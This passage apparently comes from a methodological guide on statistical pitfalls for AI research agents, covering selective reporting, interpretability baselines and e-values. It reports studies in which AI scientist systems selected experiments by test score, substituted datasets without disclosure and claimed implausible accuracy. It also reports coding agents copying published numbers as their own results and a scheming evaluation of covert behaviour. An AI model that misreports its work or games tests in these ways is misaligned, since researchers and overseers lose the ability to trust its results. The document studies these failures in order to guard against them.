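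A better comparison would choose one revision in advance, such as the last, and test it against the original on new prompts. If the two were equally good, the win rate would then be 50%. A second comparison could have the language model write five one-shot explanations, keep the best, and test it against the best from a refinement run, again on new prompts. This would show whether the feedback helps or whether the benefit comes from having five attempts.

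### Keeping the best run

The same selection can happen with whole experiments. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two "AI scientist" systems, which plan experiments, run them and write a paper. Machine learning researchers are supposed to choose between methods using training and validation data, and keep a separate test set for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems would instead choose the experiment with the best test score.

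For each of 20 projects, the researchers took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Before the reversal, a system called The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results. Afterwards, it chose that experiment 49% of the time. The rate for the other system, Agent Laboratory, rose from 1% to 10%. The part of each system that picks a winner had access to the test scores and gave them weight, although nobody had asked for this.

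Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 trained on the test data, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that they picked whichever measure of accuracy made their results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice of measure depended mostly on which one the instructions listed first. But The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced the dataset with a smaller or invented one and did not always mention this in its paper. In four of 20 runs it reported an accuracy of 97% or more, although errors in the supplied labels should have limited it to about 70% or 80%.

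An agent that uses a language model to grade transcripts can also vary the grader. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues had 18 language models label texts for 37 social science tasks, using several wordings of each prompt, and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the correct labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Even when a reasonable combination was chosen without trying to produce an effect, the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, though more of these errors were missed effects than false ones. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026) warn that a researcher can adjust prompts, model settings or the output format until the desired result appears.

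These forms of selection compound, because a report is free of false findings only if every worthless hypothesis fails every test. Suppose an agent investigates five worthless hypotheses on separate data and takes five looks at each. Someone runs three such investigations and reports any finding that turns up. Each hypothesis has a 14.2% chance of producing a false finding, so it has an 85.8% chance of producing none:

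$$1 - 0.858^{5} \approx 0.54 \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.858^{15} \approx 0.90$$

The risk of a false finding is 54% for one investigation and 90% for three. Both risks are lower if the hypotheses overlap or the runs share data, because the tests then tend to succeed or fail together, but neither can be lower than the 14% risk for a single hypothesis.

### When someone asks for a particular answer

Two studies from June 2026 tested how coding agents respond when their instructions favour a conclusion. The first, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), had agents investigate whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Claude Code and Codex each made 20 independent runs with neutral instructions, which told them not to tune their results. In each run, the agent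 wrote a plan, estimated the effect in many ways, and gave a verdict. In another 20 runs, the prompt asked the agents to explore alternative defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis, neutral prompt | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| The same, when asked to confirm | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded "support", neutral prompt | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
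| The same, when asked to confirm | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, but its verdicts almost completely reversed. This was possible because it produced an average of 53 estimates per run, compared with about 16 per human team. Even with neutral instructions, a typical run had around ten significant estimates in favour of the hypothesis, so an agent looking for support could quote them without any new analysis.

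Alizadeh and colleagues trace the reversal to missing decision rules. Of the 20 neutral plans, 11 stated in advance what would count as support, and none of those runs found it. When the prompt asked for confirmation, only eight of the 20 plans had such a rule, and 18 runs concluded that there was support. Those 18 must include at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule, but also at least six of the eight with one. Three runs openly loosened their standard, including one that adopted a new counting rule because 16 of its 18 main estimates were in the hypothesized direction. So a rule in the plan offers little protection unless someone checks that the agent followed it.

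Claude Code was doing what the prompt asked, and the experiment doesn't show that it would distort a verdict without being asked. With neutral instructions, 10% of its runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy, close to the 11% of human teams that did. When the prompt applied weaker pressure, telling the agents only that they believed this, their average estimates barely moved. They reached that conclusion slightly more often, but chance could explain the difference. Human teams with anti-immigration views had produced somewhat more negative estimates than neutral teams, so the agents may have been less influenced by a stated belief than people were by their own.

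In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 language models simulated data on hospital mergers, with a known true effect on prices, and added hints about which conclusion would be welcome. The models most likely to be right without a hint were often the ones whose conclusions changed most when given one. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable analyst sees more defensible ways to analyse the data, and so has more room to choose a convenient one.

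In the second June study, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) asked earlier versions of the same two agents to reproduce 221 results from the original data and code. Ten were impossible to reproduce because necessary material was missing, which tested whether the agents would say so. Both agents recognised the problem every time when they had only the data and code. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code recognised it 63.3% of the time and Codex 90.0%. When they were also asked to match the paper's results, Claude Code recognised it 70.0% of the time and Codex 60.0%.

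For Claude Code, the harm came from having the paper, and the request made no clear difference, while for Codex most of the harm came from the request. Both agents tended to take numbers from the paper and present them as results. An agent that remembers the published account of a circuit could make the same mistake. But the request also made Codex more persistent. Its share of unfinished tasks fell from 12.2% to 0.5%, and its overall accuracy rose from 65.4% to 74.1%.

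### What agents change

People made all of these mistakes long before agents did, but they worked more slowly. Gluud and Thorlund note that in the early 1970s most clinical researchers used paper forms and hand calculators, and seldom had results in time to check them midway through a study. InterpAgent can write and test four revisions of an explanation in about three minutes, for less than a cent with GPT-4o mini. Time and cost therefore do little to discourage checking the results after every prompt, or running twenty investigations at once.

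An agent can also lose track of abandoned attempts more easily than a human researcher can. A human who has tried an analysis twenty times will probably remember at least some of the failures, but an agent often starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. On the twentieth run, it can therefore report in good faith that it ran only one test.

A computer can record everything an agent does, which is hardly possible with a person. InterpAgent already saves all its prompts, scores and interventions. Luo and colleagues tested how much such records help by having a language model check AI-written research for four kinds of flaw. Half of the projects had the flaw being checked for. With the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code added, it was right 74% of the time. For selective reporting of the best result, it caught 67% of cases,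 up from 32%, and wrongly flagged 27% of the sound projects.

Even a complete log of one run contains nothing about the others. Readers need a record of every run from the system that launches the agent, including cancelled and discarded runs, to know how many attempts it took to produce a finding.

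## Writing a claim about model internals that can be tested

An agent can avoid all of these mistakes and still not know when to stop, because nobody has defined exactly what it is trying to show. For example, the claim that head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M "attends to the previous token" held in only 42% of the 150 passages that Haklay and colleagues checked, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Checking 15,000 passages would cut the margin to less than 1 point, but it wouldn't show whether the label is right without a threshold for how often the head must attend to the previous token.

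Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims that other people can falsify and reproduce. Such a claim has to specify the component, the behaviour, the population of prompts, the size of the effect, and what the effect is compared with.

### Turning a label into a claim

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, gave the head its label while studying how Pythia models handle the sentence-completion task used in the investigation of head 9.9. In their 70 template sentences, the head supposedly carries the first mention of the giver's name forward by one token, which helps later heads notice when the name is repeated. Haklay and colleagues' 150 passages came from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since a head could do one thing at names in template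 sentences and another in ordinary text. But the agent's experiments on the sentence-completion task didn't consistently show the pattern either, so the label may be doubtful even for that task.

The choice of measure matters too. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied the same kind of head using an average. If $A(i, i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to the token before it, then for a sentence of $n$ tokens the score is

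$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A(i, i-1)$$

This average can rank heads differently from a count of how often the previous token gets the most attention. Suppose one head always gives 0.3 of its attention to the previous token and 0.1 to each of seven others. It scores 100% on the count but only 0.30 on the average. Another head gives the previous token 0.9 of its attention half the time and none otherwise, so it scores 50% on the count and 0.45 on the average. Heads also often put spare attention on the first token of a text. Haklay and colleagues' attention tool leaves that token out and rescales the rest, which can change which token gets the most attention.

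A testable version of the claim might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Component | Head 2.6 of the released Pythia-160M at the end of training |
| Behaviour | The previous token gets more attention than any other, leaving out the first token |
| Population | One random position in each of 150 passages drawn at random from the Pile |
| Size | In at least 80% of passages |
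| Comparison | More often than for 95% of the model's other 143 heads |

The 80% is a judgement about what the label should mean, and someone who disagrees can change it before the test. If the 42% came from a test like this, the claim would clearly fail. A claim of "more than a third of passages" would pass with a p-value of about 0.02, but only if somebody had chosen the one-third threshold before seeing the result.

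The first row names one particular model because a finding about head 2.6 in one training run is little help in predicting which head does the same job in another. Trott compared nine runs, differing only in their random seed, at each of four Pythia sizes. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged at a similar point in training, but their position in the network varied more.

Trott also warns that an attention pattern is not enough to establish what a head does. Haklay and colleagues checked 40 heads in LLaMA-7B that earlier researchers had labelled "value fetchers", meaning that they retrieve the right object in puzzles about which box contains what. Over 500 examples, individual heads attended most to the right object between 2% and 90% of the time. For the head that scored 90%, replacing its value with one from a different prompt raised the probability of the right answer in 15%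 of cases, which should be rare if the head is helping. "Attends to the right object" and "helps to produce the right answer" are separate claims, and an agent has to test each one it reports.

### Why beating chance proves so little

The comparison with other heads is included because the obvious null hypothesis, that the head has no preference for the previous token, is too easy to reject. With 100 tokens in each passage, a head with no preference would put the previous token first in one or two passages out of 150. Head 2.6 did so in 63, which would give a minuscule p-value even though the head fails the 80% test. Almost any head that favours nearby words would also give a very small p-value.

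*Dead salmon* is a name for the extreme case. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain appeared to respond because the researchers had tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, since many of its methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests removes only the false findings that are easiest to rule out.

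In one experiment, researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations in each layer of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. The researchers then repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the probes on the real BERT did not do significantly better at any layer. Probes can work on a random network because it still preserves information about its input, so a review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful".

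The test itself is simple. If $k$ out of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value of $1/21 \approx 0.048$ if none of them matches the trained network. The film review result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and BERT's later layers did show a growing advantage over random networks. But a claim that training produced the sentiment information has to be about that advantage, which is much smaller than the advantage over guessing.

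It also matters which parts of the network are random. To test whether Pythia-160M represents where places are, researchers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the network, and randomised the layers above. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. The model does represent location, but most of the information the probe finds is already in the embeddings.

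Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on randomised Pythia models, then had a language model explain 100 features from each autoencoder and score the explanations. In many settings, especially with larger models, the explanations scored about as well as those for the trained model. But features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety.

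This suggests also testing the informal French feature on informal French prompts that don't contain the word "ouais". If the agent's French prompts kept using that word, a feature that responded only to "ouais" could beat the matched controls in pair after pair, and the agent could mistake it for a feature that responds to informal French in general.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used a real language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. However, one of the three versions let feature directions move up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, which is enough to line up moderately well with a real feature. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real, though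 these results don't show that trained features are meaningless.

### Comparing an intervention with a random one of the same size

Zero effect is an even weaker null hypothesis for interventions, because pushing a network's activations hard enough in any direction will change its output. The agent should compare the effect of pushing in its chosen direction with the effect of equally large pushes in random directions.

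*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering directions derived from contrasting examples of a behaviour with three kinds of control. The steering directions produced an average gain of 0.124 in the behaviour, while random directions of equal size produced 0.001. Directions derived from the same examples with shuffled labels also had almost no effect, as did directions that disrupted the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the steering directions did. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but it doesn't show that the model uses that direction to produce the behaviour, or that no other direction would work.

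Removing features requires the same care. An agent that compares removing ten strongly active features with removing ten random ones may only be measuring how much activation it removed. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the control set until removing the set takes away about as much total activation as removing the strongly active features.

Random directions can also produce effects that look meaningful. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that some reliably changed the tone of a model's writing, making it "melancholic" or "atmospheric", for example. They almost never changed the narrative, whereas real features did so much more often. An agent that found a "melancholy feature" by steering should be more suspicious of its finding than one that found a feature for telling stories.

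The same choice comes up with circuits, which are sets of connected components that supposedly carry out one task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models and two that they had built in by hand. One test asked whether knocking out a circuit did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came only from the rest of the model, but the one for completing Python documentation failed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

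A stricter test checked whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model. Its null hypothesis is favourable to the circuit, stating that it beats the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The circuit passes unless the data reject this hypothesis, so passing is easier with less data. For example, a circuit that beats the model on only 20% of prompts would pass with 2 wins out of 10, where the p-value is about 0.17 or more, but would fail decisively with 20 wins out of 100.

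All four discovered circuits failed this test, so none passed for lack of data. But an agent using the test could make a circuit pass by stopping data collection early. To prevent this, the null hypothesis should be that the circuit and the model differ substantially, so the agent needs enough evidence to reject it before claiming that they are similar.

### When prompting would have been enough

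Another rival explanation for the result of an audit that uses internals is that the agent might have found the same thing by talking to the target. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Pando* (2026), designed a benchmark to separate these two sources of evidence. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules, such as "yes if oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70". Each input had ten fields, and the rule used between one and four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third were not trained to explain themselves.

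An investigating agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the other 90. The table gives its accuracy in percent:

| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
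| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model had no training in explaining itself, an agent was right 74.9% of the time with sparse autoencoder features and did just as well without them. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each field influenced the decision, did help. According to Zhong and colleagues, the other tools mostly picked up which fields were in the input and their values, not which fields the model used.

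Even relevance patching looks less impressive against a stronger baseline. Without access to internals, a simple program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups. However, its design relied on knowledge of the form the rules took, which an auditor usually wouldn't have.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new input $X$, $D$ the examples, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. For the best possible predictor,

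$$\text{gain in accuracy from } W \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

$I$ measures how much the tool reveals about the decision beyond what the agent already has. If the model has truthfully explained its whole rule, $I$ is zero and the tool can't help, however accurate it is. So before crediting a discovery to the target's internals, an agent should run a second agent with the same prompts and budget but without the internal tools.

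### What counts as one observation

The p-value of 0.073 for the French feature is valid only if a worthless explanation would have an independent 50% chance of winning each of the 12 pairs. Prompts that an agent writes itself may not meet this condition. If all its French prompts were also shorter than their controls, a feature that responds to short texts could win all 12 pairs. Another 12 pairs written in the same way would repeat the error.

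The agent's prompts are not a random sample either. When studying head 9.9, it wrote prompts such as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" and "Emma and David were at home. Emma listened to". These are sensible tests, but they are nearly identical, and the agent chose them because of what it had already seen. A success rate on such prompts applies only to prompts that this agent would write. To make a claim about ordinary text, the agent should draw passages at random from a named collection. If it needs invented sentences, it can write a template and have a program choose the names, verbs and word order at random.

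Repeated samples from one prompt are not new prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes between having too few questions and having too little data on each question, and repetition helps only with the second. Suppose an agent takes $k$ replies to each of $m$ prompts, and two replies to the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that these replies are worth:

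$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.6, 100 replies collected as twenty replies to each of five prompts are worth about eight independent observations, and the margin of error on a rate near 50% is around 35 percentage points instead of 10. One reply to each of 100 independently drawn prompts would take about as much compute and be far more informative. When measuring activations, repeating a prompt usually adds nothing, because the same prompt produces the same activations each time.

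The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. It is usually the prompt for a claim about one target model, but it is the model for a claim about how often an auditing method wrongly flags clean models. This is why 100 audits of five benign models provide so little evidence about a sixth.

### A fault that more data cannot fix

In 2026, researchers measured whether language models scheme, meaning they covertly pursue a goal while appearing to comply. The score was the rate of covert violations when a model believed it was in real use, minus the rate when it believed it was being evaluated. OpenAI's o1 scored +0.40, by far the strongest result in the project.

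Then the researchers read the transcripts. In some scenarios, the model had to fill in a file that initially contained only an empty list. On its first turn, the model typically only read the file. The scoring program checked the file too, found that the required items were missing, and recorded a covert violation. A violation on any turn counted against the whole run, whatever the model did afterwards. Of the 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives. After the researchers fixed the program, o1's score fell to zero.

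Ten times as many runs would have made the false result look more certain. Corrections for repeated checking would not have helped, because they deal with chance and this error occurred nearly every time. A run in which the model does nothing would have exposed the fault immediately.

The same team nearly misread the score of a detector that worked as designed. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that a harmful successor was about to be deployed. The detector found covert action in 12% of 60 runs. The researchers had been about to treat that score as a measure of whether the model responded at all, which made it look mostly indifferent. In the other 88% of runs, the model had objected openly.

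Some experiments can't settle a claim even when every measurement is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. An agent switches B off, sees that the output is still right, and concludes that A is the mechanism. Another agent switches A off and concludes that B is the mechanism. Repeating either experiment wouldn't reveal the mistake. To find it, the first agent has to test what its explanation rules out. If A were the whole mechanism, setting A to 0 while leaving B alone would always give 0, but the network still outputs 1 whenever the input is 1.

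### What to check before testing begins

Before collecting the data that will decide the claim, the agent or the person running it should do the following:

1. Write down all five parts of the claim, along with a result that would count against it.
2. Name the most plausible boring explanation and choose a control that would reproduce it. For a claim that training created a feature, this is a random network. For steering, it is a random direction of equal size, and for a discovery credited to internals, an agent that can only prompt.
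3. Run the whole analysis on a case where the answer should be no, such as shuffled labels or a model that does nothing, and on one where it should be yes. Shi and colleagues' two hand-built circuits served the second purpose, and both passed the strict tests.
4. Read at least ten raw transcripts or activation records next to their scores, including some that the scorer marked as negative.
5. Decide what counts as one observation and how to draw the sample.

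Most of these checks take little time. Shuffling labels needs no new runs of the target, and randomising one block of a network takes seconds. Reading transcripts takes longer, but the team with the faulty scorer concluded that reading ten would have caught both of its errors.

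## E-values: evidence that stays valid whenever the agent stops

Even when a claim is precise, repeated checking raises the risk of a false finding. That risk was 8.6% for an agent that tested its French explanation after every pair from the 12th to the 24th. Stricter thresholds help only if the agent knows in advance how often it will check. With e-values, an agent can check after every prompt, stop at any time, and still keep the risk at or below 5%.

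### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-value is easiest to understand as the winnings from a bet. Suppose an agent has an explanation that predicts which of two prompts will activate a feature more strongly. The null hypothesis is that these predictions are right half the time, no better than chance. The agent starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets on the predictions at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true.

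At those odds, money on the right outcome doubles and money on the wrong outcome disappears. The agent thinks a good explanation would be right about 75% of the time, so before each pair it puts 75% of its money on a hit and 25% on a miss. A hit then multiplies its wealth by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and a miss multiplies it by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. After $h$ hits and $m$ misses, the agent has

$$M = 1.5^{h} \times 0.5^{m}$$

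If the explanation is worthless, hits and misses are equally likely, and the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The agent might get lucky, but on average it makes no money. Large wealth is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, build an approach to statistics on this idea, which they call testing by betting.

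To keep the false positive rate at 5%, the agent reports a finding when its wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Eight hits in a row bring its wealth to 25.6, and thirteen hits with three misses bring it to 24.3. It takes nearly two hits to make up for each miss.

The French explanation had 9 hits in 12 pairs, which would give a wealth of 4.8. A hit on the thirteenth pair would raise this to 7.2. The ordinary p-value would then fall below 0.05, but the betting agent would need three more hits in a row to reach its threshold.

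### Why the agent can stop at 20

An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The agent's wealth after any fixed number of pairs is an e-value. Large e-values are rare under the null hypothesis, and the proof takes one step. Take an e-value $E$, round every result of 20 or more down to exactly 20, and round every smaller result down to 0. This can only lower the average, which was at most 1 to begin with. So 20 times the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1, and the probability is at most 5%. For any level $\alpha$,

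$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,P\!\left(E \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \mathbb{E}[E] \le 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P\!\left(E \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

This is Markov's inequality. It covers a single test, run at a time the agent chose in advance. An agent that decides when to stop as it goes needs an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is an e-value whenever the agent stops. The decision to stop can depend on all the data so far, but not on future data.

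Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, warn that a series of e-values is not always an e-process. For example, if each toss of a fair coin scores 2 for heads and 0 for tails, each score averages 1 and is therefore an e-value, but someone who stops at the first head will always finish with a 2. An agent would make the same mistake if it computed a separate e-value from each batch of prompts and reported the best one. Multiplying the batches' e-values together is safe, as long as each has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that came before.

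For wealth built up this way, the French mathematician Jean Ville proved a much stronger result in 1939. If the null hypothesis is true, then

$$P\!\left(M_n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha$$

where $M_n$ is the wealth after $n$ pairs. Ville's inequality covers every moment at once. However long the agent continues and however often it looks, its wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

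To see why, suppose the agent stops betting as soon as it has 20 units and keeps the money. Keeping the money is also a fair bet, with a multiplier of 1, so the agent's wealth after 1,000 pairs still averages at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it has at most a 5% chance of holding 20 or more by then. It holds that much if and only if its wealth reached 20 at some point during those 1,000 pairs. The same argument works for any number of pairs, so the 5% limit holds even for an investigation that never ends.

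A wealth threshold can protect an agent that never stops testing from false positives, unlike a fixed p-value threshold, because an agent betting on a worthless explanation tends to lose its wealth. Its log wealth falls by an average of 0.144 per pair, so after 50 pairs it would typically have less than a thousandth of a unit left. Most of the risk of a false positive therefore comes in the early pairs, before its wealth has fallen far.

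The real false positive rate is somewhat below 5%, mainly because wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. Counting every possible sequence of hits and misses in the worked example gives a rate of 2.8% within 24 pairs and 3.1% within 30. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) shows how to bound the false positives that could still occur after that. They add at most the probability that a genuine 75% explanation has not yet passed, divided by 20. After 30 pairs that probability is 24%, which adds at most 1.2 percentage points, so even an endless investigation would have a false positive rate of at most 4.3%.

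### What the guarantee requires

The agent has to fix each bet before it sees the outcome, and it has to count every pair. If it misses on a pair and then discards that pair as badly worded, the game is no longer fair. If it loses most of its money and starts again with a fresh unit, the restart is a second attempt with its own 5% risk.

The agent doesn't need independent observations, though. It can write each pair of prompts in response to the last, as long as a worthless explanation would have at most a 50% chance of winning the new pair. This condition can fail for the same reasons that spoil a p-value, such as French prompts that are all shorter than their controls.

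The same bet is valid against any worthless explanation that is right at most 50% of the time. If one were right only 40% of the time, for example, the average multiplier would be 0.9. When a null hypothesis allows many possibilities and no single bet covers them all, the agent can play a separate game against each one simultaneously and report the smallest wealth, which is how Chugg and colleagues describe an e-process.

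Wealth can also fall after it has reached 20. If the agent continues from 24.3 and misses twice, it has 6.1 left. It may still report a finding at the 5% level, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest wealth reached as well as the final wealth. But Ramdas and colleagues point out that the running maximum is not an e-process, so the agent can't present 24.3 as its current evidence and should report both numbers.

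### Choosing the bet

Because wealth multiplies, its logarithm adds up, and this makes it easy to estimate how long an investigation will take. If the explanation really is right 75% of the time, log wealth grows by an average of

$$0.75 \ln 1.5 + 0.25 \ln 0.5 \approx 0.131$$

per pair. The target is $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, so the agent needs about 23 pairs, or one or two more if one allows for the jump past 20. About half of such investigations finish within 19 pairs.

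The bet in the example is the ratio of two probabilities: how likely the outcome would be if the explanation were right 75% of the time, divided by how likely it would be under the null hypothesis. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. Ramdas and colleagues explain that when the alternative is a single distribution, betting its likelihood ratio makes log wealth grow faster on average than any other bet. But an agent seldom knows the true hit rate, and a poor guess can be costly:

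| True hit rate | Growth in log wealth per pair, betting on 75% | Pairs needed, betting on 75% | Pairs needed, betting on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.034 | Usually never gets there | 149 |
| 65% | 0.021 | 143 | 66 |
| 75% | 0.131 | 23 | 23 |
| 90% | 0.296 | 10 | 8 |

An explanation that is right 60% of the time is better than chance, but an agent that bets as though it were right 75% of the time will usually lose money. The explanation would have to be right about 63% of the time for that bet to break even. Betting too aggressively reduces power, but it doesn't threaten the false positive rate, which is safe with any fair bet.

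One remedy is for the agent to split its money, putting half a unit into a game that bets on 60% and half into one that bets on 90%, and add the two accounts. Its total will always be at least half of what it would have had by putting everything on the better bet. If the true rate is 60%, reaching 20 takes at most about 183 pairs, compared with 149 for an agent that bets only on 60%. An agent that bets only on 75% would probably never reach it. The agent has to choose the split before seeing any data.

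Alternatively, the agent can estimate the hit rate from the earlier pairs before each new one and bet on that estimate. The obvious estimate, hits divided by pairs, is dangerous. After eight straight hits it equals 100%, so the agent would bet everything on a ninth, and a miss would leave it with nothing for the rest of the investigation. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and recommend smoothing the estimate. A simple version adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, so the agent bets on 9/10 after eight straight hits. Its wealth is then 28.4, slightly more than from betting on 75% throughout. After thirteen hits and three misses, it has only 6.9, compared with 24.3 from betting on 75%, because it had to learn the rate while betting.

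The agent can also bet on outcomes other than hits and misses. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) credits Waudby-Smith and Ramdas with using bets to estimate the average of any quantity with known limits. Suppose a grader scores each prediction from 0 to 1, and the null hypothesis is that the average score is at most 0.5. The agent can multiply its wealth by 0.5 plus the score, so a score of 0.8 gives a multiplier of 1.3. A perfect score gives 1.5 and a zero gives 0.5, as in the original game.

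Low wealth doesn't show that the null hypothesis is true. Chugg and colleagues give the extreme case of a gambler who never stakes anything and finishes with 1 unit whether or not the null is true. In the worked example, a wealth of 0.05 is strong evidence for a hit rate of 50% over one of 75%, but it is also compatible with a hit rate of 60%. An agent that wants to report that there is no effect has to bet against the hypothesis that there is one.

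### Estimating a rate while looking at it

A wealth of 20 shows only that the explanation beats chance, which is a weak claim. To find out how often the explanation is right, the agent can play against every possible hit rate at once. In the game against a rate $p$, it sets odds that would be fair if $p$ were true. If its own estimate is $q$, a hit multiplies its wealth in that game by $q/p$ and a miss by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The rates that survive are those against which it has not made enough money:

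$$C_n = \{\, p : M_n(p) < 1/\alpha \,\}$$

The result is a confidence sequence, a range that the agent updates after every observation. There is at least a 95% chance that the true rate stays inside the range throughout. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only at one sample size, which the agent must choose beforehand.

With the smoothed estimate, 13 hits in 16 pairs give a confidence sequence that runs from 45% to 98%, compared with 54% to 96% for an ordinary interval. The confidence sequence still includes 50%, although the agent that bet on 75% throughout has already ruled it out. This is partly because the agent now has to learn the rate and partly because it has to guard against errors in both directions. With 130 hits in 160 pairs, the range narrows to between 70% and 90%.

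A confidence sequence suits claims that include a threshold, such as the claim that head 2.6 of Pythia-160M gives the previous token the most attention in at least 80% of passages. The agent could draw passages at random and stop once the whole confidence range lay above or below 80%. If the head did this in 63 of 150 passages, the range would be 29% to 55%, so the claim would fail even if the agent had checked after every passage.

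### The price compared with a fixed plan

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the ancestor of these methods in the 1940s to inspect goods in batches. His sequential test uses the same running likelihood ratio but has two boundaries. The investigator rejects the null hypothesis if the ratio reaches the upper boundary, accepts it if the ratio reaches the lower one, and otherwise takes another observation. For a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%, Wald's formulas give boundaries of about 16 and 0.21.

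The upper boundary can be 16 instead of 20 because the agent gives up on some good explanations at the lower boundary. Any run of hits and misses that takes the agent's wealth to 16 is at least 16 times as likely with a 75% explanation as with a worthless one. If 80% of good explanations pass, at most 80%/16 = 5% of worthless ones can. But if the agent ignores the lower boundary and keeps testing, it will eventually pass nearly all good explanations, and the limit for worthless ones rises to 1/16, or 6.25%. Wald's test therefore guarantees the 5% limit only if the agent follows the stopping rule. Ramdas and colleagues compare e-processes to the later "power-one" tests of Darling and Robbins, which have no lower boundary and allow testing to continue indefinitely.

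The main alternative to e-values is a group-sequential plan. Like McPherson's table for doctors, it fixes the number of looks in advance and uses stricter thresholds to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look, while alpha-spending methods specify in advance how much of the 5% the investigator may use by each stage.

The French example shows what each approach costs. Suppose that a good explanation is right in 80% of pairs:

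| Plan | False positive rate | Power | Average pairs if the explanation is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test after 24 pairs, needing 17 hits | 3.2% | 91% | 24 |
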